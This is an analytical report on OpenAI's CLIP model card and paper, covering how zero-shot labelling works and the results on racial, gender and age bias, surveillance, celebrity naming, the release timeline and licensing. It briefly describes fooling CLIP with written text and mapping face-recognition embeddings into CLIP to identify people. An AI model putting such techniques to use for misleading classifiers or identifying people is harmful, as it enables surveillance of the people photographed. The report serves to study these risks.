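# OpenAI's CLIP Model Card and Broader Impacts Analysis (January 2021)

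## What CLIP does and what its model card permits

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an AI model built by OpenAI that scores how well a piece of text matches an image. OpenAI announced it in a blog post, *CLIP*, on 5 January 2021 and published the code and a model card the same day.

OpenAI set out what it thought CLIP was fit for in two documents. The *Model Card*, dated January 2021, is a short text with no named authors. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, a 48-page research paper by Radford, Kim and ten colleagues (2021), describes how they trained and tested CLIP, and its Section 7 discusses the harm CLIP might do. The arXiv preprint is dated 26 February 2021.

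Hugging Face, a site where people share models, reprints OpenAI's *Model Card* next to CLIP's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). According to a notice there, the text is "taken and modified" from OpenAI's repository. The copies for ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, and the much larger ViT-L/14 have the same wording on use, data and limitations, but differ in the line that describes the image encoder.

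### How CLIP sorts images

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text that had accompanied it. The model's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its text encoder turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. They fed in 32,768 image-text pairs at a time and adjusted both encoders so that the embeddings of a true pair pointed in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs did not.

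That one skill is enough to sort pictures into categories that a user names in words, with no training examples for those categories. This is zero-shot classification, and it goes like this:

1. The image encoder turns the picture into an embedding.
2. The text encoder does the same for each label. Users normally put the label in a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", because single words were rare in the training text.
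3. The program takes the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and each label's. This is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles.
4. It multiplies each similarity by 100. The factor comes from training, where Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep the process stable, and the instructions in OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository give 100 as the value in use.
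5. It applies a function known as softmax, which turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100.

In symbols, if label *i* has similarity *s*ᵢ, its probability is exp(100*s*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(100*s*ⱼ) over all the labels *j*.

For example, a photograph might have a similarity of 0.27 with "a photo of a dog", 0.25 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.22 with "a photo of a rabbit" (these numbers are invented). Multiplying by 100 gives scores of 27, 25 and 22, and only the gaps between them affect the result. If the dog label has a weight of 1, the cat label, 2 lower, has a weight of e⁻², or about 0.135, and the rabbit label, 5 lower, has a weight of e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. Dividing each weight by the total, 1.142, gives about 88%, 12% and 1%, which sum to 101% because of rounding. The 88% for the dog label looks confident even though the three similarities were close together.

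If the user deletes the dog label, the score for "cat" jumps from 12% to 95%, even though the picture and the model haven't changed, because the percentages must add up to 100 across the remaining labels. CLIP would also score a photograph of a teapot as some mixture of cat and rabbit, since it can only choose from the labels it is given. It can answer "none of these" only if the user adds that as a label, and it then scores that label like any other phrase.

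CLIP can choose only from the labels it is given. Radford and colleagues list this as a limitation compared with captioning systems, which can produce new descriptions. They call the user's choice of labels and wording "class design". It matters more for CLIP than for older classifiers because any developer can invent a class "and the model will provide some result". In one of their examples, a user gives CLIP pictures from a department store and asks it to pick out the shoplifters, and it will pick some whether or not the pictures show any.

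The wording of the labels also affects CLIP's accuracy, even on harmless tasks. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of object, putting each label into "a photo of a" raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 different phrasings added another 3.5. The best version of CLIP reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, an earlier vision model. ResNet-50 had learned from 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures, while CLIP's zero-shot classifier used none of them.

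The researchers also tested CLIP with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the features a model produces from labelled examples. They ran labelled pictures through the image encoder and fitted a logistic regression to predict each label from the resulting numbers. They did not use the text encoder. On ImageNet the probe reached 85.4%, about nine points above the zero-shot score.

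A linear probe measures how much useful information CLIP's features contain, while a zero-shot test measures what a user gets by typing in labels. The card's accuracies for guessing gender, race and age from faces match the paper's linear-probe results, so they don't measure how well CLIP performs when someone types in "man" and "woman". The card's only indication of this is a general remark that OpenAI used probes "in many cases".

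### What the card allows and rules out

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which UCSB Library (2026) lists as the seminal work on the format. According to *A template for model cards* (Garbin, 2021), they proposed a short document giving a model's intended uses and its test results across different groups of people because systematic bias in commercial systems had been discovered only after release.

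OpenAI's card names AI researchers as the main intended users. OpenAI expects them to study CLIP's robustness, biases and other limits, and hopes that people will also use it for interdisciplinary work on the effects of such models. The card focuses on researchers because OpenAI built CLIP to learn what makes vision systems robust and to test whether one model could handle arbitrary image classification tasks, not for general deployment. The actual audience is probably wider. Hugging Face has counted about 23.7 million downloads of CLIP's ViT-B/32 version in a single month, though the count does not separate research from products, or people from automated systems.

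The broadest restriction is that any deployed use, "whether commercial or not", is "currently out of scope", which rules out a charity's free app as well as a company's paid product. OpenAI's reason is that performance varies with the set of labels, as the dog and cat example shows. It writes that its safety assessment showed "a high need for task specific testing" and concludes that "untested and unconstrained deployment" could do harm.

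This argument counts only against deploying CLIP untested, so it is narrower than the rule it supports. A museum that had fixed a list of labels and tested them thoroughly on its own photographs would have answered the objection, but its deployed catalogue would still be out of scope. Presumably that is why the rule includes the word "currently". But OpenAI does not describe what testing would be good enough, or say who would decide when deployment could be allowed.

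The card is less strict about some uses short of deployment, where testing explicitly lifts the restriction. OpenAI advises against "image search in a constrained environment" unless there has been thorough in-domain testing with "a specific, fixed class taxonomy". This means testing CLIP on the kind of pictures the search will handle, with a list of categories that stays fixed afterwards. The reason is again that CLIP's performance varies across label sets. Radford and colleagues single out image retrieval and search as a promising use of CLIP, but much of that promise lies in being able to type any query, which a user who follows the card has to give up.

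OpenAI puts "certain use cases" in surveillance and facial recognition "always out-of-scope regardless of performance of the model", so no test result can bring them into scope. Radford and colleagues write in a footnote that a model can be unfit for a use because it performs badly or because AI is inappropriate in that area in the first place. The exclusion of these uses seems to rest on the second reason, unlike the clause on deployment, which rests on the first.

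OpenAI's model card puts certain surveillance and facial recognition uses "always" out of scope, but the reason given does not quite support "always". OpenAI writes that using AI for such tasks "can be premature currently", given the lack of testing norms and of checks to ensure fair use. If those norms and checks were developed, the reason would no longer apply, and the card does not specify whether the exclusion would remain. The most natural way to reconcile the two is to read the exclusion as guidance for individual users. A company can test its own system, but it cannot supply norms and checks for a whole field, so anyone considering CLIP for monitoring a crowd should treat that use as excluded. Even on that reading, the scope is unclear, because the card does not list which use cases "certain" covers.

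The last restriction is that users should limit CLIP's use to English, because OpenAI did not purposefully train or evaluate it in any other language. This clause does not include the word "currently", but the reason given suggests a practical remedy, which is for somebody to run the missing evaluations.

OpenAI's model card states CLIP's limitations briefly. The model struggles with fine-grained classification and counting, and it has fairness and bias problems that depend heavily on class design. In the paper's zero-shot tests, the best version averaged 37.2% across 100 types of aircraft. It counted the objects in simple synthetic scenes correctly 24.8% of the time, while guessing among the eight possible answers would give 12.5%. The paper also reports, though the card does not, that CLIP scored 88% on handwritten digits, worse than a plain logistic regression on the raw pixels.

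OpenAI cautions that linear probes, which it used to evaluate CLIP, can underestimate what a model can do. This is mildly good news for people hoping to use CLIP, but it means that a low probe score is weak evidence that CLIP lacks a capability someone could misuse.

### The training data

According to the card, the training data came from crawling "a handful of websites" and from existing image sets such as YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million photos. Radford and colleagues drew up 500,000 search queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and looked for image-text pairs whose text contained one of the queries. They took up to 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects would not dominate, and called the resulting dataset WebImageText, or WIT. About 15 million of its pairs come from YFCC100M, from which the researchers kept only photos with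 English titles or descriptions.

OpenAI acknowledges that because much of CLIP's training data comes from the internet, it better represents the people and societies most connected to it, who tend towards "more developed nations, and younger, male users". This looks like an inference from who is online. The card has no counts of the countries, ages or sexes in the images, and the people who post pictures are often not the people in them. The warning is sensible, but it doesn't give users the information they would need to correct for the skew.

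In the same part of the card, OpenAI says it collected the data to study robustness, in a "mostly non-interventionist manner". It declined to release the dataset and does not intend it to be the basis for "any commercial or deployed model". CLIP is itself built on that dataset, so this statement, read literally, again puts deployment outside OpenAI's intentions. This time the card does not include the word "currently" or mention testing, so the museum's thorough tests would not make its use an intended one.

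OpenAI is inconsistent about whether it filtered CLIP's training data. In the model card, it states that it crawled only websites with "policies against excessively violent and adult images", and that these sites "allowed us to filter out such content". In the paper, Radford and colleagues call the image-text pairs "unfiltered and uncurated", and in the announcement OpenAI describes the data as "unfiltered, highly varied, and highly noisy". The only content filter the paper describes is for English text in YFCC100M.

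The statements may be compatible. "Allowed us to filter out" may mean only that OpenAI chose sites with strict rules, which had already done some filtering, and then took whatever matched its queries without filtering individual images itself. The phrase may instead mean that OpenAI ran its own filter, in which case the paper's description is wrong. Outsiders cannot determine which is true by looking at the data.

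A filter for violent and adult content would have addressed only part of the problem. According to the paper, the unfiltered pairs result in CLIP "learning many social biases". An ordinary portrait with a demeaning caption would pass such a filter because it is neither violent nor adult.

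## OpenAI's tests for demographic bias

Radford and colleagues looked for demographic bias in Section 7.1 of the CLIP paper, mainly by running the model on photographs of faces. They measured how well it guessed people's race, gender and age, how often it gave people demeaning labels, and whether it labelled male and female politicians differently.

The faces in the first two tests came from a dataset called FairFace. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) say they built it because existing face datasets contained mostly White faces. They collected 108,501 photographs and aimed to balance them across seven race groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. The dataset also has two gender categories and nine age bands.

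Kärkkäinen and Joo had three crowd workers judge each face in FairFace and kept an answer if at least two agreed. If all three differed, the researchers tried three more workers and dropped the photograph if those disagreed too. Nobody asked the people in the photographs how they identify, so accuracy on FairFace means agreement with crowd workers' impressions, on faces where most of the workers agreed.

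### Accuracy on faces

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on FairFace both zero-shot and with a linear probe trained on FairFace's labels. Here are their results next to the figures in OpenAI's model card:

| CLIP's task | Faces | Linear probe | Zero-shot | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess race | White | 93.4% | 58.3% | about 93% on average |
| Guess race | All other groups | 92.8% | 91.3% | about 93% on average |
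| Guess gender | White (lowest) | 96.5% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| Guess gender | Middle Eastern (highest) | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| Guess age band | White | 63.8% | 57.1% | about 63% on average |
| Guess age band | All other groups | 63.1% | 54.3% | about 63% on average |

The card's reliance on probe results makes little difference for gender, although its claim of more than 96% accuracy for every race would be false for zero-shot use, where the user types in labels and accuracy on White faces is 95.9%. Zero-shot accuracy is seven to nine points lower than the probe's for age, and 35 points lower for identifying the race of White faces. The probes here overstate zero-shot accuracy, whereas the card warns that probes can understate performance.

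Earlier studies had found that commercial systems classified gender less accurately for women and for people with darker skin. Zero-shot CLIP's average accuracy was 96.9% for men and 97.0% for women, and its accuracy across the seven race groups varied by only about two percentage points.

The race figures are oddly high, though, because telling FairFace's seven groups apart is hard even for models trained to do it. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) reports seven-way accuracies of 72% for FairFace's own model, 64.2% for zero-shot CLIP and 75.7% for the best system in its comparison. A simple probe that reached 93% on the same task would have far outperformed all of them. Radford and colleagues probably scored race in broader groups, perhaps just White and non-White. If so, 91.3% is the share of non-White faces that CLIP gave any non-White label, even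 a wrong one.

On either reading, zero-shot CLIP failed to label about four in ten White faces as White. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, found a possible reason in the ViT-B/32 version. How well a face matched the "White" label correlated with how well it matched "person" at 0.60 to 0.82, compared with 0.11 to 0.40 for the Black, Asian and Latino labels. If "White" adds little to "person", the label does little to distinguish White faces, and a more specific label can easily outscore it. The linear probe doesn't use the text encoder, which would explain why it doesn't have this problem.

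Radford and colleagues warn against treating high accuracy as fairness. They write that a company might cite good results on underrepresented groups to justify using facial recognition, then deploy it in ways that affect some groups more than others. In their own tests, zero-shot CLIP guessed gender slightly more accurately for Black faces than for White ones (96.7% against 95.9%), but it was also much more likely to label a Black person as an animal.

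### Animal and crime labels

That finding comes from a test for denigration harm, which is harm from a demeaning label. Radford and colleagues had zero-shot CLIP sort 10,000 FairFace images into 21 categories. Fourteen categories covered men and women of each of the seven races, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"), and three were crime-related ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). Google Photos had previously labelled African Americans as gorillas, an incident that Kärkkäinen and Joo mention.

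The last column below adds the two rates together:

| FairFace group | Non-human label | Crime-related label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% | 30.8% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% | 30.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% | 32.0% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% | 21.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

CLIP gave non-human labels to 4.9% of the images, or roughly 490 photographs. Black faces got them most often, at almost twice the rate for Indian faces and 2.6 times the rate for White ones. About one in four White and Indian faces got crime labels, compared with about one in six Black faces, and men got them more often than women (16.5% against 9.8%). The combined rates for both kinds of label don't show these racial differences, because they are nearly equal for Black, White and Indian faces.

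*Explaining CLIP's Performance Disparities on Data from Blind/Low Vision Users* (2024) summarises these results as CLIP classifying people of colour as non-human more often than White people, and males as criminal more often than females. It omits that White faces had the highest rate of crime labels. The claim about people of colour is also too broad. Four of the six non-White groups had lower non-human rates than White faces did, and the simple average of the six is 4.9%, below the White figure of 5.5%. The broad category obscures that Black people were the group CLIP most often labelled as animals.

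These rates don't show that CLIP associates White people with crime most strongly. CLIP had to choose one of the 21 labels, so it could choose a crime label either because that label fit a face unusually well or because the correct label fit badly. The accuracy test suggests that "White" labels fit White faces badly, which may account for some of the 24.9%. Similarly, the low rates for East Asian faces may only mean that "East Asian" labels fit them well. Radford and colleagues don't report the underlying similarity scores, which would help to settle this.

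### Adding the label "child"

Young people did worst in this test. CLIP gave non-human labels to about 14% of people under 20 and crime labels to about 18%. For people aged 20 to 60, the rate of crime labels was about 12%. Radford and colleagues therefore ran the test again with one extra label, "child". These are the shares of faces that got either kind of demeaning label:

| Age | Original 21 labels | With "child" added |
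|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

In its announcement, OpenAI reports that the combined rate for people under 20 fell from about 32.3% to about 8.7%. No adult age band changed by more than 1.3 percentage points.

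The softmax arithmetic from the dog and cat example shows how adding one word can have this effect. Suppose a photograph of a five-year-old has a similarity of 0.27 with "animal" and 0.25 with the best race-gender label. Ignoring the other labels, the scores are 27 and 25, so "animal" gets about 88%. Adding "child", with a similarity of 0.28, changes the percentages to about 71% for "child", 26% for "animal" and 4% for the race-gender label. These similarities are invented but realistic, since Wolfe and colleagues measured averages between about 0.26 and 0.30 for faces and labels of this kind.

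For a 45-year-old, "child" might have a similarity of 0.20, so it would get almost none of the total and the top label would stay the same. Teenagers fall in between, which fits the table, where their rate halves but stays well above that of younger children.

In the example, adding "child" leaves the similarity between the photograph and "animal" at 0.27. "Animal" is still more than seven times as probable as the race-gender label, the same ratio as before, and CLIP would choose it if a developer left out "child". The extra label prevents the demeaning output but doesn't remove the association that CLIP learned in training.

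The results for adults are better evidence than those for children. The original test's ordinary labels were for men and women, so a toddler had no good match, and forcing CLIP to choose among bad matches may have exaggerated the problem. Adults had suitable labels in both versions of the test, yet CLIP still gave demeaning ones to between 9% and 19% of them, depending on their age.

Radford and colleagues conclude that class design can be a key factor in both performance and bias. That seems right, and it puts a heavy burden on developers, who would have to anticipate every kind of person who might appear in the pictures and supply a suitable label for each. The researchers found the gap for children only because they had age labels for every face and broke the results down by age. They don't report results by race for the test that added the label "child", so it is unclear how much of the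 disparity for Black faces remained.

### Members of Congress

The third set of tests used photographs of members of the US Congress and followed a method that Carsten Schwemmer and colleagues had used to study commercial image-labelling services. Radford and colleagues first checked whether CLIP would recognise women in positions of power as women. CLIP identified the gender of every member correctly. The researchers attributed this partly to the photographs, which were clear and well centred, unlike many in FairFace.

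OpenAI then gave CLIP a list of 300 occupations and looked at every label whose probability passed a threshold, first 0.5% and then 4%. An even split would give each label about 0.33%, so the two thresholds are about 1.5 and 12 times an even share.

At a probability threshold of 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

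A second version used all the labels that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's image services had returned for the same photographs. CLIP attached words about hair and appearance, such as "brown hair" and "blonde", more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. Only four occupations went more often to women: "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge". When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5%, CLIP also gave men more words about appearance, but these were "suit", "tie" and "necktie". The descriptive words it used for women remained uncommon for men.

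How much the low-threshold labels matter depends on the product. An app that shows only the best label would label these people lawmakers and never display "nanny". But the similarity scores behind a 0.5% label and a 4% label are close. By the softmax formula, an eightfold difference in probability corresponds to a gap of only about 0.02 in cosine similarity, the same as between the dog and cat labels in the earlier example. A search engine that ranks photographs by how well they match "housekeeper" has no threshold, so even a slight tendency to match the word with women could affect which pictures come first. Radford and colleagues do not specify what "sufficiently" safe behaviour would be for a deployed system.

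### The choice of faces, labels and categories

All the FairFace results depend on one set of photographs, and CLIP may have been trained on some of them. Kärkkäinen and Joo took most of their faces from YFCC100M, which also supplied some of CLIP's training data. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024) later used similar labels with a different set of faces.

The rates for demeaning labels could also be higher or lower with different labels, as the "child" result shows. The researchers chose four non-human words and three crime words, and offered no neutral option such as "a person". The exact wording is also not public. *CLIP FairFace Classification*, an online research note that tried to repeat the gender test, therefore used guessed phrases such as "a photo of a white man" and got an average of 95.1%, about two points below OpenAI's figure.

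The crime labels are also flawed because a photograph of a face cannot show whether someone is a thief. Every such label was an error, whoever received it, and better class design would not make the task sensible. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that their results raise wider questions about using face images to classify people in this way.

In a footnote, Radford and colleagues also question the race and gender categories. They write that such classifications have "inherent problems" and that FairFace leaves out entire large demographic groups, "effectively erasing such categories". Kärkkäinen and Joo, who created FairFace, had dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few examples. Radford and colleagues kept the categories to compare their results with earlier work. As a result, these tests could not detect harm to anyone the categories omit, including people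 who are neither men nor women.

None of this undermines the main finding, because a test with narrow coverage can still show that a harm exists. But such a test can't rule out a harm, so the 0.0% non-human rate for East Asian faces, for instance, applies only to the labels and photographs OpenAI used. A developer using different ones would have to test again.

### The August 2021 paper

Seven months after CLIP's release, OpenAI's researchers republished much of this material in a short paper, *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021). It repeats the denigration test, the "child" experiment and the Congress labels with the same numbers, along with a test of naming celebrities. It leaves out the tests on CCTV images, the FairFace accuracy tables and CLIP's perfect score in classifying the gender of members of Congress. It also notes that CLIP "wasn't designed to be used as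 a multilabel classifier", which is how the Congress test used it.

VentureBeat called the paper an audit in *Audit finds gender and age bias in OpenAI's CLIP model*. The audit was internal, since five of the six authors were at OpenAI and the sixth, Jack Clark, had done the work while employed there.

The new contribution is mostly the argument built around the results. Agarwal and colleagues object to calling a model "better" because it scores higher on a chosen test of capability, which they consider "inaccurate - and potentially dangerously so". They want the word to also cover a model's likely uses and effects, including its effects on the people who interact with it. CLIP's own results support them, since its high accuracy on gender did not indicate that it would give some people animal labels. But they don't explain how to weigh capability against these effects, so someone choosing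 between a more accurate model and one that demeans fewer people would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up. They leave it to the wider research community to develop evaluations that cover likely uses and effects.

They also specify that the denigration test used ViT-L/14, the large version of CLIP, which OpenAI did not release until January 2022. The original paper was less explicit, but it had a general rule that "CLIP" meant ViT-L/14 with extra training on higher-resolution images unless the text said otherwise. By that rule, the FairFace accuracies come from a large model too. Hugging Face shows the same accuracies on its page for the much smaller ViT-B/32, so the bias figures there probably come from a different model.

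## Surveillance tests, the staged release and the withheld data

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on surveillance tasks in Section 7.2 of their paper, using CCTV images and photographs of celebrities. They write that they included surveillance because they considered it important to society and wanted to help others develop norms and checks, and that they did not mean to show enthusiasm for it.

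### CCTV images

The researchers took 515 images from 12 video sequences of real outdoor scenes. They wrote captions by hand and gave CLIP at least six to choose from for each image. CLIP chose the right one 91.8% of the time, while random guessing would have scored at most 16.7%.

They then added at least one caption that was nearly right, such as "parking lot with red car" for a parking lot with a white car. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the near miss 40.7% of the time. These figures add up to 91.8%, the same as the score on the easier test, so CLIP apparently recognised the kind of scene as often as before. But when it did, it picked the right caption over the near miss only about 56% of the time. With one near miss per image, random guessing between the two captions would give 50%.

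Radford and colleagues also tested CLIP on small details by having it choose between two options, for example that a person was or was not standing in the corner. Its results were close to chance.

The high score is therefore less worrying than it looks, because it measures whether CLIP can identify the kind of place a camera shows, which whoever installed the camera already knows. Someone monitoring a car park wants to know which car is there or whether anyone is near it, and CLIP could barely tell. The 515 images are also less varied than their number suggests, because each video sequence supplied about 43 of them and frames from one sequence tend to look alike.

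### Naming celebrities

For the other test, Radford and colleagues gave CLIP about 8,000 photographs from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and used people's names as the labels. They did no extra training, so CLIP could only name people whose faces and names it had linked while learning from web data. These are the results for ViT-L/14:

| Names to choose from | Accuracy | Random guessing | Accuracy divided by chance |
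|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.2% | 1% | 59 |
| 1,000 | 43.3% | 0.1% | 433 |
| 2,000 | 42.2% | 0.05% | 844 |

Increasing the number of names from 1,000 to 2,000 lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. This suggests that CLIP could recognize some of the faces well enough that extra names did not lead to wrong answers, and could hardly recognize the others at all.

OpenAI described the results as noteworthy for a model with no training on the task, but "not competitive" with widely available commercial systems. It did not give those systems' scores. CelebA contains mostly lighter-skinned people, and the researchers could not control for race, gender or age, so the test doesn't show whether CLIP names people in some groups more reliably than in others.

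### Whether CLIP adds anything to surveillance

Radford and colleagues argue that CLIP has little appeal for the most common surveillance tasks. Facial recognition already has large datasets and strong specialised models. CLIP was not designed to locate objects in a picture or trace their outlines, and tools built for those tasks, such as Detectron2, are widely available.

OpenAI was more concerned about niche uses for which no good dataset or model exists. For example, someone who wanted to find people carrying a particular kind of banner would once have had to collect pictures and train a classifier. With CLIP, they can type a phrase instead. The results may be poor, but this method takes much less skill and no training data.

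The reassuring part of this argument depends on people using CLIP instead of a specialised system. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) combined the two. A face recognition system turns a face into an embedding and compares it with embeddings of known people, so it can't name anyone whose photograph is not on file. Rubab and colleagues fitted a linear transformation that converts these embeddings into CLIP's, then looked for the closest match among 500 celebrity names. With the best of four face recognition models, they got the right name 63.0% of the time, against 0.2% by chance. They fitted the transformation without using photographs of the people they tested.

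With CLIP, a user can identify people in images by supplying a list of names instead of a file of labelled photographs. This works only for people whom CLIP learned to name in training, so it threatens public figures much more than private individuals. But comparing CLIP's accuracy with that of specialised systems, as Radford and colleagues did, would not reveal the risk of using the two together.

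### The forecast about faces and names

Radford and colleagues predicted that more powerful models would need fewer training images to associate a face with a name. They pointed to the celebrity scores of four versions of CLIP, where the two biggest did best. But of the other two, RN50x16 used about four times as much computing power as RN50x4 and scored slightly lower on all three lists of names. The researchers also didn't report how many training images each celebrity had, so the scores don't measure how many a model needs.

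Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, tested more directly whether a model could identify a person. They used CLIP models from organisations other than OpenAI and trained some themselves, because they needed to know who was in the training data. For each person, they gave the model up to 30 photographs, 1,000 possible names and 21 ways of phrasing the label. They took the name that the model chose most often for each phrasing, and counted the person as identified if that name was right for at least one phrasing.

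A ViT-L/14 model trained on 400 million image-text pairs recognized about three in five of the people who appeared in only 25 to 50 of those pairs. With a smaller training dataset of 2.8 million pairs, the recognition rate was about two in three for people who appeared in ten images and 24.9% for people who appeared in one. On the smaller dataset, the test wrongly counted fewer than 1.8% of people who were not in it as recognized.

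These results support the concern behind the forecast, since most celebrities have far more than a few dozen images online. The evidence for a trend is mixed. Among models trained on the 400 million pairs, ViT-L/14 recognised more people than smaller versions, but model size made no noticeable difference on the smaller dataset. The test is also easier than naming a stranger from one photograph, because it pools many pictures of the same person.

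Rubab and colleagues tested OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on single photographs. It chose the right name from 500 celebrities 88.7% of the time. The much larger ViT-L/14 scored 59.2% with 100 names in 2021. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at this task. The two tests used different celebrities, and Rubab and colleagues also averaged several phrasings of each name and adjusted the embeddings before comparing them.

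CLIP was much better at naming well-known people. When Rubab and colleagues grouped people by how many photographs they had in another face dataset, CLIP's accuracy rose from 16.0% for those with one photograph to 87.1% for those with more than 50. Two later models, MetaCLIP and SigLIP, scored only 70.1% and 47.0% on the 500 celebrities, so newer models aren't always better at naming people.

Rubab and colleagues also ran a test closer to real surveillance, in which only half the people photographed were on a watchlist. They set the threshold so that 1% of photographs of people not on the list caused a false alarm, or about 100 in every 10,000. At that threshold, CLIP correctly identified the person in 55.5% of the photographs of people on the list.

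### The release from January 2021 to April 2022

OpenAI released nine versions of CLIP over 15 months, mostly starting with the smaller ones, a pattern called staged release:

| Released | Version | Parameters | Celebrity accuracy (100 names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | RN50 | 102 million | Not reported |
| January 2021 | ViT-B/32 | 151 million | Not reported |
| March 2021 | RN101 | 120 million | Not reported |
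| March 2021 | RN50x4 | 178 million | 52.8% |
| July 2021 | RN50x16 | 291 million | 52.7% |
| July 2021 | ViT-B/16 | 150 million | Not reported |
| January 2022 | RN50x64 | 623 million | 56.4% |
| January 2022 | ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 59.2% |
| April 2022 | ViT-L/14@336px | 428 million | Not reported |

The commit history of OpenAI's *clip-vit-large-patch14* (2022) on Hugging Face shows someone adding ViT-L/14 files on 26 January 2022.

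The paper gives no celebrity scores for either version that people could download in January 2021. This gap mattered because one of those versions, ViT-B/32, could name famous people, as Rubab and colleagues found. Outsiders also had to wait at least a year to repeat the denigration test on the version OpenAI had used. That version was either ViT-L/14, which Agarwal and colleagues name, or ViT-L/14@336px, the original paper's default, which came out 15 months after the first release.

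In March 2021, OpenAI published a post about individual neurons, the small computing units inside CLIP, with an accompanying paper, Goh (2021), *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. The researchers studied the RN50x4 version of CLIP by generating images that activated a neuron as strongly as possible and by finding the existing pictures that activated it most. Many neurons each responded to a single idea in different forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man.

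Some of CLIP's neurons combined ideas in harmful ways. OpenAI found a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responded to Latin America, and a neuron that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The last is consistent with the denigration test, in which CLIP gave non-human labels most often to Black faces. It can't directly explain that result because the test used a different version of CLIP, but both versions were trained on the same data and may have learned the association from it.

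OpenAI expected such associations to remain whether people used CLIP zero-shot or trained it further for a task. It also found that written words could override the rest of a picture. A neuron for finance responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers used this to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten text could also mislead CLIP, so a person might defeat a CLIP-based camera with pen and paper.

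OpenAI released RN50x4 and RN101 in the same post to support this kind of research. It was "still determining if and how" to release large versions, and hoped outside study of the available ones would inform its decisions. The post does not say which findings would have counted for or against release. The order of release is consistent with caution about larger models, but OpenAI's launch post, paper, card and March post do not give that as the reason.

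### The licence and the model card

OpenAI's code repository for CLIP has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. The licence does not prohibit deployment or surveillance. The repository's instructions link to the model card, but users can download CLIP without accepting the card's terms. A company that builds CLIP into a product therefore goes against OpenAI's advice without breaking the licence, though laws on privacy and biometric data still apply.

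It is less clear whether the MIT licence covers the weights. Cubert's *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)* (2026), a page that hosts an exact copy of one version, lists the licence as "unknown" because the code downloads the weights from a separate server and OpenAI has not published a separate licence statement for them. Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, lists OpenAI's model as MIT-licensed and "free for commercial use".

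If Roboflow is right that the licence covers the weights, the card is only advice. If it does not, users have no written permission to rely on, and a court might consult the card to decide what OpenAI had implicitly allowed. Someone with a valuable product built on CLIP would have good reason to ask a lawyer.

CLIP has been widely used despite this uncertainty. Besides the 23.7 million monthly downloads of ViT-B/32, Hugging Face has counted about 6.4 million in a month for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, used ViT-B/32 to filter image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept those whose image and text CLIP scored as similar enough. The resulting dataset, LAION-5B, contains 5.8 billion pairs, according to LAION's *Large Scale OpenCLIP*.

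LAION also describes two uses in image generators. In one, a program creates a picture, uses CLIP to score how well it matches the user's text, and adjusts the picture to raise the score. In the other, a generator such as Stable Diffusion takes CLIP's embedding of the text as its input. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that this might let a generator produce pictures of real people from their names alone.

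LAION later trained its own CLIP models, and their model cards repeat OpenAI's exclusions of deployment and surveillance almost word for word. Repeating them had little visible effect. *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* (Wortsman, 2023) lists Stable Diffusion 2, a public image generator, among the systems that use these models.

A model card can't control what people do with downloaded weights, so a developer has reason to test what someone determined to misuse a model could achieve. OpenAI did this in 2025 for its open-weight language models, gpt-oss. It trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even the resulting model stayed below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI had tested CLIP without trying to make it better at surveillance.

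### The withheld data

OpenAI's model card explains that the training data is private because OpenAI does not intend it to be the basis for any commercial or deployed model. Withholding the data prevents other companies from training on it, but they can still deploy the weights that OpenAI trained on it, which is much cheaper than training a new model.

Because OpenAI withheld the data, its descriptions of it are also hard to check. The March 2021 post adds to the conflicting accounts of filtering by calling the data "a curated subset of the internet", while the paper calls it "uncurated".

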